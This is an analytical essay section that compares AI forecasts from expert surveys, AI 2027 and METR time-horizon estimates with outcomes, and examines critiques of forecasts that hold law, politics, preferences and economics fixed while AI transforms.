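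Most explanations of why Keynes's fifteen-hour week never arrived assume that people can still earn more by working longer. A lawyer may work through an afternoon because taking it off would cost her £500 in fees, but she loses that reason once nobody will pay for her time. She might then work fewer than fifteen hours a week without having satisfied any of her wants. Solow concludes that in such an economy everyone would need a claim on the income from capital, and remarks that little thought has gone into how to arrange this.

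## Forecasts of AI progress checked against what happened

People remember Keynes's forecast because of how it turned out. AI forecasts are a fairer sample because survey organisers collect hundreds of them before anyone knows the outcome, then publish both the hits and the misses. Some of the misses predicted progress too early and others too late.

### Expert panels and benchmark scores

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of more than 300 AI experts, 60 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on forecasting questions of all kinds) and 1,400 members of the public. In late 2025 it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI score to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After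 the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on the problems from one calendar quarter, matching the 2030 forecast more than four years early.

The gap looks smaller when we count problems. A reader commented under the report that the set had only 15, so GPT-5.2 solved five, while a score of 14 percent would have meant about two. The forecast was certainly too low, but only by about three problems. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them.

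The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete, are more informative. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest horizon at an 80 percent success rate was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

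The experts' year-end forecast implied growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months. That is a doubling about every seven months, which matches the long-run trend since 2019. Growth since 2024 had been faster, so the forecast looks more like the result of an outdated doubling time than of exponential growth bias, the tendency to extend exponential trends as straight lines.

The median expert gave 2030 as the year by which an AI system would manage eight-hour tasks at 80 percent success. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. Together with the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, the 2030 answer implies that the length of tasks AI can manage would then double only once every two and a half to three years. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown. But the medians of two questions needn't describe any one person's view, and some people may have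 answered the second question without working out the growth rate their answers implied.

Earlier panels also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that superforecasters in its 2022 tournament had given a probability of 2.3 percent to the gold-level result that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts in the field had given it 8.6 percent. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1. The superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84, while a forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. One question proves little, but the same forecasters also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

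A self-selected group of enthusiasts did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses 421 people's forecasts of where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most came through the newsletter and social media posts of a project called AI Digest. Half of the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

| | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
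|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
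| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was close to the outcome on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. OpenAI's o3 model had already scored 71.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 24 percent on FrontierMath, which made those results easier to forecast for anyone who took it into account. The largest miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI found that some forecasters who explained their answers had judged by how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend, and that others had expected companies to hesitate to publish high scores in hacking. Some forecasts for RE-Bench exceeded the highest score the test's designers thought possible.

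People in this survey who expected human-level machines before 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who expected them later. A good record of predicting next year's test scores is therefore little reason to trust someone's date for AGI. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert gives 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. For this forecast, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost. Panellists also had to predict when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists, so their answers are partly forecasts of other people's opinions. An earlier question about what panellists would say in 2030 had caused similar confusion, and the institute revised its report, *Introducing LEAP*, after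 criticism.

### AI 2027 and other forecasts that ran ahead

The best-known forecast of fast AI progress is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Co-author Eli Lifland says in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that this timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. He adds that such a detailed story is unlikely to come true in full, but that a vague one would have been less useful.

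The scenario contained enough numbers for its authors to check it, and they did so in early 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives each quantity a pace, which is 0.5 if a milestone expected after six months took twelve. Overall, they found that progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as predicted.

The figure depends on how one averages, so "65 percent" is less precise than it sounds. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule. The authors averaged within each category first, so that compute wouldn't dominate, and got 58 to 66 percent. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Their choice seems sensible, since the main uncertainty is how much ability a given amount of compute produces.

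Individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. Progress on the time horizon was 1.04 times the pace in a central version of the authors' model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained a graphing error.

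If everything continued at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in compute and staff. The calculation applies a rate from the scenario's early stage to its final stage, when AI systems do the research and speed everything up, and events in 2025 could hardly test that final stage.

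The record for 2026 is also mixed. In a reply to a critic on Second Thoughts, a commenter who is apparently one of the scenario's authors says that revenue has moved further ahead of the predictions since the grading. In a November blog post, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi argues that AI is also speeding up AI research several months ahead of the scenario. He relies on METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did before October 2025. The time horizon, however, is well behind. The central version of the authors' model has it reaching about three working weeks (120 hours) at 80 percent success by the end of 2026. To get there from Mythos's three hours in May, it would have had to double about every six weeks.

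Less careful forecasts were more clearly wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* collects several, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. Another forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that during 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. None did, so his Brier score was 0.36. That is worse than a 50 percent forecast would have scored, but much better than the superforecasters' score on the Olympiad, because he had allowed a 40 percent chance of failure.

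Some forecasters have changed their dates without waiting for a result. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the expected date for "weakly general AI", a system that can pass several specified tests, moved later between August 2025 and July 2026. The *AI 2027* team also lengthened its timelines during 2025. The earlier forecasts haven't failed, since the question remains open, but the changes show that people can come to expect the larger milestone later even while test scores keep rising. Opinion can also turn quickly. In November 2026, Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that AI was better at AI research, and improving faster, than he had realised, and that he now expected full automation of that research sooner.

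### What a time horizon measures

Many of these disputes depend on METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. For that paper, researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then gave the same tasks to AI models. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, most models attempted each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve relating a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time the task took people.

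We can write that curve as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50 percent horizon (the task length at which it has a one-half chance of success), and *k* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Mythos's 50 percent horizon of 16 hours and 80 percent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes give a *k* of about 0.84. With these values, the formula predicts success on about 91 percent of one-hour tasks and 32 percent of 40-hour tasks.

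A horizon of 16 hours therefore refers to how long a person would take on tasks like those in METR's set, most of which have results that a computer can check. It doesn't mean that the model works for 16 hours, or that it can take over any job that takes a person two working days.

The fit becomes unreliable when a model solves most of the longest tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Without them, the 50 percent point lies beyond the longest tasks, and METR has to extrapolate from the formula. This is why METR could give only a lower bound for Mythos.

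*How to game the METR plot* argues more broadly that once METR assumes a curve of this shape, a new model that solves even one more task will almost certainly appear to continue the exponential trend. This is a good reason to distrust small differences between neighbouring models, but it can't explain a rise from minutes to many hours. The author also objects that METR adds models mainly when it expects them to beat the best so far. That doesn't seem damaging, since a chart of the best performance should leave out weaker models.

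METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Recent models can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relies on a report by The Information. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports some weaker results. When models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

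The horizon may also be a poor measure of what AI can do inside a company. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam accepts that the charts may be right about benchmarks but argues that they badly overstate what AI can do in practice. From the laboratories' own figures, he estimates 80 percent horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, respectively 33 and 41 times shorter than extrapolations from benchmarks suggest. Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, while someone who knows the particular field may need only a tenth as long.

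If the gap stayed the same, progress would only arrive later than forecast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at a doubling every four months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, and if so, no fixed delay will correct the forecasts. But his evidence for this covers only a few months at one company, and he adjusted the figures himself to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

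### How much the doubling time matters

Forecasters who agree on today's horizon can still disagree widely about the horizon two years from now. On his site *Old/New*, Dror Poleg lists METR's fitted doubling times as 188 days since 2019 and 129 days since 2023. The two fits use nearly the same data but start in different years.

The table below starts from 16 hours in May 2026 and continues at each rate. The last column starts with the four-month doubling but levels off at a ceiling of 1,024 hours, chosen only for the example. The table is an illustration, since the 16 hours was itself a lower bound from a test that was nearly too easy to measure Mythos.

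| Months after May 2026 | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Levelling off at 1,024 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 6 | 45 | 29 | 43 |
| 12 | 128 | 53 | 114 |
| 18 | 362 | 95 | 267 |
| 24 | 1,024 | 172 | 512 |
| 36 | 8,192 | 565 | 910 |

After two years, the four-month rate gives 1,024 hours, about half a year of full-time work, and the seven-month rate gives about 170, or one month. An AI system that can do a month's work still needs someone to give it the next job, while one that can do half a year's work might run a whole project. An error in the starting figure matters less than an error in the rate. If the true horizon in May was 32 hours, every exponential figure in the table doubles, so the forecast reaches each level one doubling time earlier.

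The levelling curve shows why it is so hard to see a slowdown coming. The standard formula for such a curve is

*H*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

*L* is the ceiling, *r* the early growth rate and *t*₀ the time at which the curve reaches half its ceiling. Long before *t*₀, the 1 in the denominator is tiny compared with the other term, and dropping it leaves the pure exponential *E*(*t*) = *L* × e^(*r*(*t* − *t*₀)). A little algebra gives the exact relation between them:

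*H*(*t*) = *E*(*t*) × (1 − *H*(*t*)/*L*)

So when the curve has reached a given percentage of its ceiling, it is that same percentage below the exponential. If the ceiling is 1,024 hours, the curve is 1.6 percent below the exponential at 16 hours, and no measurement of time horizons is close to precise enough to detect that. At half the ceiling the gap is an obvious 50 percent, but by then the slowdown is well under way.

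November's time horizon of about 40 hours, a working week, is close to the six-month values for both the exponential with a four-month doubling and the levelling curve, so it doesn't show which of them progress is following. A seven-month doubling would also have led to 40 hours if the horizon in May was really 22 hours, so the figure is weaker evidence against that rate than it looks. The comparison with May is also uncertain because METR changed its tasks in between.

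### Extending the trend or asking what drives it

*Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, compares people who doubt the trend to beachgoers who carry on as usual when the sea suddenly draws back. It calls the habit of underestimating AI "exponential blindness". Its example is a University of Pennsylvania preprint, evidently the S-curve paper by Ge and colleagues discussed earlier. The essay says new models from OpenAI and Anthropic effectively debunked the preprint on the day it appeared.

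Later measurements contradicted the curve in that paper. But as the table shows, a new model would still follow the trend if progress were far below a ceiling, so a single release can rule out a low ceiling but not a later slowdown.

Others want to know what causes the growth before they assume it will continue. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025) expects large language models to plateau because of their design. A model passes information through a fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3) for each word or part of a word it produces, so it can take only a limited number of steps for each one. It can reason for longer by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, but Lunt thinks this loses too much information. He concludes that these models will become good at recalling and manipulating information but stay poor at making the new connections that important discoveries need.

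Lunt also objects to the way *AI 2027* reached its dates. For the step from an AI that codes better than any person to one that does AI research better than any person, *AI 2027* listed four possibilities, which would take zero, two, five and five years at a human pace. It gave them probabilities of 15, 25, 30 and 30 percent. Lunt asks why the figure should be 30 percent and not some other number, and finds only guesswork. He's right that averaging guesses doesn't turn them into evidence. But the numbers made it possible to check how far off the forecast was, and Lunt admits that his own forecast comes from intuition.

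His predictions run to the end of 2027, so it's too early to judge them. He expects AI to make no important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November would be strong evidence against that if it holds up. He also expects people to widely acknowledge that language models are reaching a plateau, but METR's latest figures are evidence against a plateau. The models' failure to design a single useful test fits his account better.

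Arguments about what drives AI progress have also led people to expect too much. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing fairly compelling reasons to expect very fast progress in 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. He had thought this might produce a 50 percent horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached about three and a half hours. He estimated that the horizon was doubling every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024, so growth had sped up but without the jump he had considered possible.

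In both cases, extending the recent trend would have given a more accurate forecast so far than reasoning from the technology. But we can't tell from the trend when it will end, and whether people will still matter depends on where AI stands many doublings from now. To forecast that, we need to know whether the causes of growth will persist.

The most direct recent evidence about a cause comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR's researchers saw evidence from inside the company, but Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative, so outsiders can read the conclusion but can't check most of the reasoning.

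### Revenue, radiologists and public opinion

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, gives a popular summary of the record. He says AI models become impressive as fast as optimists about AI progress predict, but useful only as fast as sceptics predict. If he is right, people tend to underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how soon it will change everything else.

The standard example is radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years have passed, and if Garicano is right that AI now reads many scans as well as the best doctors, Hinton's technical forecast was at least partly right. But he mistakenly treated reading scans as the whole job. Hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones, so following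 his advice would have caused a shortage.

Public opinion has also moved less than people expected. The enthusiasts in Epoch AI's survey predicted that about 2 percent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The actual share was about 0.6 percent. Some had forecast more than 5 percent because they expected AI to disrupt the job market and make people worry about its safety.

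Revenue doesn't fit the pattern. The same people, who expected more from AI than almost anyone else, forecast $16 billion for the three companies, and the outcome was nearly twice that. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also seem to have expected revenue to double or triple. It grew almost fivefold, so even a forecast of tripling from the correct figure, to $19.2 billion, would have been far too low.

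These outcomes are compatible, since a company can start paying for AI in an afternoon, while a hospital takes years to reorganise its work and public opinion in a country may take longer to change. But the label "social effects" is too broad, because it covers forecasts that were wrong in opposite directions as well as forecasts with ranges too wide to be proved wrong. *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress* (Piper, 2025) describes a chart from a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas analysis in which income per person in 2034 is roughly ten times today's, zero because humanity is extinct, or close to the old trend.

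There is good evidence that expert panels have set their benchmark forecasts too low, though the enthusiasts' forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. The evidence that social change comes later than people forecast is much weaker. Hinton's prediction is famous because it was wrong, and nobody seems to have collected the social forecasts of 2016 as systematically as researchers now collect benchmark forecasts.

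## Forecasts that change the technology and keep the rest of the world fixed

Hinton expected software that reads scans to replace a whole profession. Forecasters make the opposite mistake, projection, when they assume that today's laws, jobs and markets will stay the same despite the new technology. Two essays from early 2026 criticise this mistake, one among animal advocates and the other among economists.

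### Cultivated meat and the farm lobby

Companies make cultivated meat by growing animal cells in steel tanks instead of slaughtering animals. Nobody can yet produce it cheaply in bulk, and many animal advocates hope that AGI will solve the technical problems. In *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, Dickens (2026) objects to what some of them expect to happen next. One advocate he quotes writes that the bans on cultivated meat result from farm lobby pressure, which AGI has no obvious way to reverse. Another expects the movement to need skilled campaigners and policy experts when cultivated meat becomes available.

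Dickens argues that AGI, by definition, can do anything a person can do, only faster and more cheaply. That includes campaigning and policy work as well as laboratory work, so the movement won't need human campaigners or policy experts. A change that large would also transform politics and the economy. *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That* concludes that either AI progress slows down or superintelligence makes the world radically strange. Dickens finds it implausible that AI will transform technology while factory farming carries on.

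He also reverses the sentence about lobbies, since he sees no obvious way for the politics of 2026 to keep any influence after AGI. He would accept "I don't know" as an answer, but a forecaster who leaves governments unchanged because their future is hard to predict is still predicting that they won't change.

The assumption strongly affects the forecast. The advocate who wrote about lobbies gave example figures for each obstacle, stressing that they were not predictions: a 95 percent chance that AGI solves the science, 85 percent that manufacturing becomes affordable, 50 percent that regulators speed up, 40 percent that political opposition eases and 70 percent that consumers accept the product. Their product is about 11 percent. Without the two obstacles that depend on today's regulators and politicians, it is about 57 percent.

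Dickens is less convincing when he dismisses a middle outcome. A commenter on his post suggests that AI might replace all programmers yet remain unable to run a wet laboratory or do an investigative reporter's legwork. Dickens calls this virtually impossible, because programming and mathematics are the skills needed to build better AI, which would soon close the remaining gaps. His argument is a reason to expect the gaps to shrink, but better software doesn't by itself supply robots, laboratories or data from slow experiments.

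Another commenter, Hazo, argues that if people keep control of AI, they may go on wanting meat from animals. Many already find cultivated meat unnatural, and cheaper production wouldn't change that. Hazo holds a present-day taste fixed but, unlike the forecast about lobbies, gives a reason for it to last. The reason isn't decisive, since Hazo admits that AI might talk people out of the taste.

There is also a good case for planning around slower AI progress even if it is less likely. JamesÖz, another commenter, points out that today's advocates can probably do little for animals in the strangest futures, so most of their influence lies in futures where change is modest. Suppose a campaign would spare a million animals if AI progress slows and none if it doesn't. Someone who gives the slowdown a 30 percent chance should still expect the campaign to spare 300,000 animals on average. This justifies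 the campaign but doesn't make a slowdown more likely.

Dickens largely agrees, and says he accepts that some advocates plan for a world without AGI. He criticizes plans that assume AGI will make perfect meat possible while regulators stay as they would be without AGI.

Rethink Priorities' *AI and Cultivated Meat* (2026) avoids that mixture by looking about five years ahead and assuming that AGI doesn't arrive in that time. Rethink Priorities thinks AI probably won't help to overturn political bans, and that its effect on consumers' attitudes is unclear. AI could help far more with designing cell lines and the liquid the cells grow in. The report therefore advises funders who believe in the technology to prevent further bans, and adds that its findings would be irrelevant if transformative AI arrived early. Dickens's objection doesn't apply to this forecast because it is limited to a world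 without AGI.

*TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* (2026) is one such forecast. It gives transformative AI a better than 20 percent chance of producing a "technological roadmap" to clean meat within 15 years. The essay expects this to make work against factory farming perhaps two to ten times as cost-effective, so it advises the movement to build capacity and invest its money for now instead of spending it. The advice works only if money and trained campaigners can still influence farming after the roadmap arrives.

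### Hidden assumptions in economic models

Dickens also recommends *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, an essay that the AI researcher Jan Kulveit published in February 2026. Kulveit observes that an economic model reduces the world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. The mathematics is usually right, so the conclusions depend mostly on what the economist assumed or left out. Many of these assumptions are safe in an economy run by humans, and economists rarely state them. Kulveit argues that AGI could make them false.

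One assumption these forecasts keep is that only humans consume. Companies pursue profit, but in the standard models the profit ends up with human owners and workers, who spend it on things they want. An AI system with money and goals of its own could instead spend its income on computers and electricity for itself. Output might then rise steeply without making any person better off.

Economists also usually assume that people have fairly stable preferences of their own. Kulveit compares people living among far more capable AI systems to a five-year-old among adults. The child's parents can change what she wants by pointing out consequences or showing her something new, and she will probably share their religion. If AI systems could shape adults' wishes as easily, satisfying those wishes would no longer be good evidence that the economy serves people.

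A third assumption is that somebody enforces property rights. Owning a share or a house often means having an entry in a database, and that entry matters because a state will back it with force. A model in which today's shareholders are rich in 2060 therefore includes a forecast about who will hold power, even if the economist didn't intend one.

Kulveit's most concrete example concerns comparative advantage, the principle that people can gain from trading with someone who is better than them at everything. Suppose an AI system can draft 100 contracts or design ten gardens in an hour, while a person can do one of either. The AI system gives up ten contracts for each garden it designs and the person gives up only one, so the system should draft contracts and leave the gardens to her. This reasoning assumes that the AI system's time is scarce. If anyone can run another copy for $1 an hour,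 that copy designs gardens for ten cents each, and nobody will pay the person more than that for hers. She still has a comparative advantage in gardens, but she earns at most ten cents an hour from it, which is too little to live on.

Kulveit concludes that most economic modelling of the world after AGI is irrelevant or misleading, and that people would be less confused if they admitted they don't know. He suggests that modellers either include politics, military power and whatever else could reverse the result, or study one narrow question and state the limits plainly. He exempts some economists from this criticism, above all Anton Korinek, whose lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI* sets out what economics predicts about AGI.

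To show how hidden assumptions add up, Kulveit imagines an analysis that relies on ten of them, each 60 percent likely to hold. The chance that all ten hold is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. This calculation has the same weakness as the 11 percent for cultivated meat, because it treats the assumptions as independent. It also applies only if the conclusion depends on all ten. If the conclusion depends on only three, the figure is about 22 percent.

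A commenter asked Kulveit which conclusions fail once AI systems can consume or can influence what people want. The commenter thought predictions of explosive growth and of a shrinking labour share, the part of national income paid for human work, would still hold. Kulveit replied with two examples. He put the chance that the central assumptions hold at about one in a thousand for a paper by Daron Acemoglu and about one in a hundred for an essay by Philip Trammell. Those are his own judgements, and they don't answer the commenter's point about growth and the labour share.

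On growth, the commenter seems to be right. Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, an unfinished draft, treats AGI systems as extra workers in a standard formula:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3)

*Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology. If AGI systems come to make up most of the workforce and their number doubles every year, output grows by a factor of 2^(2/3), or 59 percent a year, before anyone adds capital or improves technology. (Cunningham's draft gives a third, which is too low for this formula.) As owners reinvest, output growth approaches a doubling every year, until land, energy or minerals run short. The calculation depends on AI systems that can replace workers and enough order for someone to keep building them, but not on stable human tastes or human shareholders.

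The labour share is less secure. Cunningham considers whether people will pay extra for human teachers or therapists even if they can't tell them from AI. Output of everything else would still soar, but wages might keep a substantial part of income. He doubts that this taste will last, since for two centuries people have swapped tailors and live musicians for factory goods and recordings. Predicting that the labour share will fall to almost nothing, as it does in economist Pascual Restrepo's model, therefore also means making a prediction about taste. Forecasts of who will be rich depend even more on Kulveit's assumptions, because they hold only if property rights last.

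### Slow adoption as a forecast

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that AI will change society abruptly. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them and getting people and organisations to use the products, and argue that there is a limit to how fast the last step can happen. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. So Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to unfold over decades.

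They include laws and employers in their forecast because they think both change slowly and will hold AI back. Dickens's complaint therefore doesn't apply to them, since they don't predict that AGI will do everything at once and then ignore that prediction. The disagreement is about speed, and Dickens refers his readers to a reply in which the AI Futures Project argues that AI progress has no strict speed limit and no reason to stop short of superintelligence.

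Cunningham accepts slow adoption for the sake of argument and finds it makes little difference. Suppose the output that AI makes possible doubles every year, while actual output closes only 3.5 percent of the gap each year, a pace that would take 20 years to close half of a fixed gap. After five years, possible output is 32 times its starting level, and actual output has nearly tripled because the gap has grown so large that closing even 3.5 percent of it adds a lot of output.

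This answer assumes that an organisation far behind the technology can change faster than one only slightly behind. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a hospital can reorganise only so much in a year, however good the software is. If such limits held an economy's growth to 10 percent a year, it would be about 1.6 times its starting size after five years, whatever AI had made possible. Neither assumption has been tested in conditions like these. The 20-year figure comes from the spread of earlier technologies, which people had to learn to use and which couldn't help reorganise a company.

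Some economic forecasts seem to treat AI as a normal technology even when the question rules that out. Cunningham describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey that asked experts to imagine "rapid" progress, with AI systems surpassing humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and robots able to navigate any home. Compared with slow progress, the experts expected this to add about 1.5 percent to GDP growth over 2025–2050. Some people explained these modest answers by saying that AGI could either raise or lower GDP. Cunningham replies that the experts' forecasts should then cover a much wider range, but even the pessimistic end was higher under rapid progress than in their general forecast. Perhaps the experts expect very slow adoption, or perhaps they never fully imagined the machines described in the question.

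### Predicting beyond human intelligence

A more radical position is that nobody can forecast such a world. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the classic version in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that once something more intelligent than people drives progress, progress will be much faster and will include the creation of still more intelligent minds. Models based on human history would then stop working, a point he called the singularity. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

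Vinge argued that even a person who calculates exponential growth perfectly can't say what a superior mind would do with the results, because it would think of options that she would miss. But he also predicted that the human era would end shortly after superhuman intelligence appeared, which is a very large claim about what such minds would bring about.

Chess suggests that results can be easier to forecast than the methods that produce them. Dickens observes that if you could predict the moves of Magnus Carlsen, long the world's top-ranked player, you could beat him. (Strictly, if you knew what he would play in any position, you could play as well as he does.) Yet anyone can predict that Carlsen will beat a beginner.

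The result is easy to predict because we know that Carlsen is trying to checkmate his opponent and that both players will follow the rules. If he were secretly trying to lose, or to teach a child an opening, we could predict much less from his skill. With advanced AI, we would need to know which goals the systems pursue and who set them. More intelligent systems are more likely to achieve their goals, but we can't infer those goals from their intelligence.

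Dickens lists several things he thinks we can predict about AGI, some more safely than others. The prediction that AGI would speed up most kinds of work follows almost from its definition. He also predicts that AGI will control the shape of the future, either directly or because the people in charge rely on it for most of the work. This is safe because it covers both cases, but it leaves open whether people keep a deciding role. His other predictions, that superintelligence will soon follow AGI and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals will kill everything on Earth, need separate arguments.

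### A century in a decade

We can ask how faster change would affect the people who have to make decisions during it, even without knowing what the changes will be. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, does this by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years. An event from year *y* moves to 1925 + (*y* − 1925)/10.

| Event | When it happened | When it would happen in the compressed century |
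|---|---|---|
| Discovery of nuclear fission | 1938 | mid-1926 |
| First test of an atomic bomb | 1945 | early 1927 |
| Cuban missile crisis | 1962, for 13 days | late 1928, for 31 hours |
| First people on the Moon | 1969 | mid-1929 |

Keynes's hundred years would run from mid-1925 to mid-1935, so a child born when he wrote his essay would be ten when they ended.

If everything sped up equally, nobody would notice, because people would also think, argue and hold elections ten times as fast. The danger comes from uneven speed. The paper describes another version in which technology advances at its historical pace but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They would face every decision of the twentieth century with a tenth of the time to understand it. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis, thought the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course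 if they had only had 24 hours to decide.

The argument that AI could bring such a decade relies on the growth of research effort. According to the paper, the computing power needed to run an AI model that can do a given job falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold. Together these would let the number of AI researchers grow about 25-fold a year, whereas human research effort grows about 4 percent. Suppose AI and humans each contribute one unit of research. A year later AI would contribute 25 units and humans 1.04, so the total would have grown about thirteenfold.

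Discoveries don't increase in proportion to research effort, and according to the paper, mathematics and computer science are likely to speed up more than drug development or particle physics, where researchers have to wait for experiments. A century of progress in ten years therefore remains a strong claim. The warning about decisions requires a smaller speed-up, since even a threefold one would leave a government with a third of the usual time to decide.

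A careful observer in 1925 could have worked out that faster technological change would mean hurried decisions, without knowing that one of them would concern nuclear missiles in Cuba. The paper acknowledges that most technologies of a compressed century might be ones nobody has yet imagined.

According to the paper, if a good superintelligence is coming, it makes sense to leave some problems to it, but not all. Waiting makes sense when later help will be much better and the choice will still be open. For example, searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon search far better, and most preparation for advanced nanotechnology can wait.

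Some choices will be available only for a limited time. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country before anything more capable exists to prevent it, and would then control whatever came next. Negotiating treaties and training officials take years, partly because people can't negotiate or learn much faster than they do now. Countries may also agree to share power only while none of them knows who will win the AI race. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future resources to a 20 percent chance of all of them, but once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason to share.

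That last example raises Kulveit's question about enforcement, because the agreement has to bind a winner that may be stronger than everyone else combined. The paper says that making such promises credible is very hard and suggests that AI might help. An early agreement may still be worth having, but a forecast shouldn't assume it will hold until someone explains how to make the promises credible.

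### Hopes and fears from the present

People who accuse others of projection can do it too. Dickens's picture of a radically strange future includes self-copying space probes, machines that build things atom by atom, and Dyson spheres, which would surround the Sun and collect its energy. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the spheres in 1960. A commenter called titotal objects that Dickens simply assumes AI will build everything people have already proposed. Titotal suggests that someone in 1965 would have been baffled by a future with immensely powerful computers in people's pockets but no astronauts beyond the Moon.

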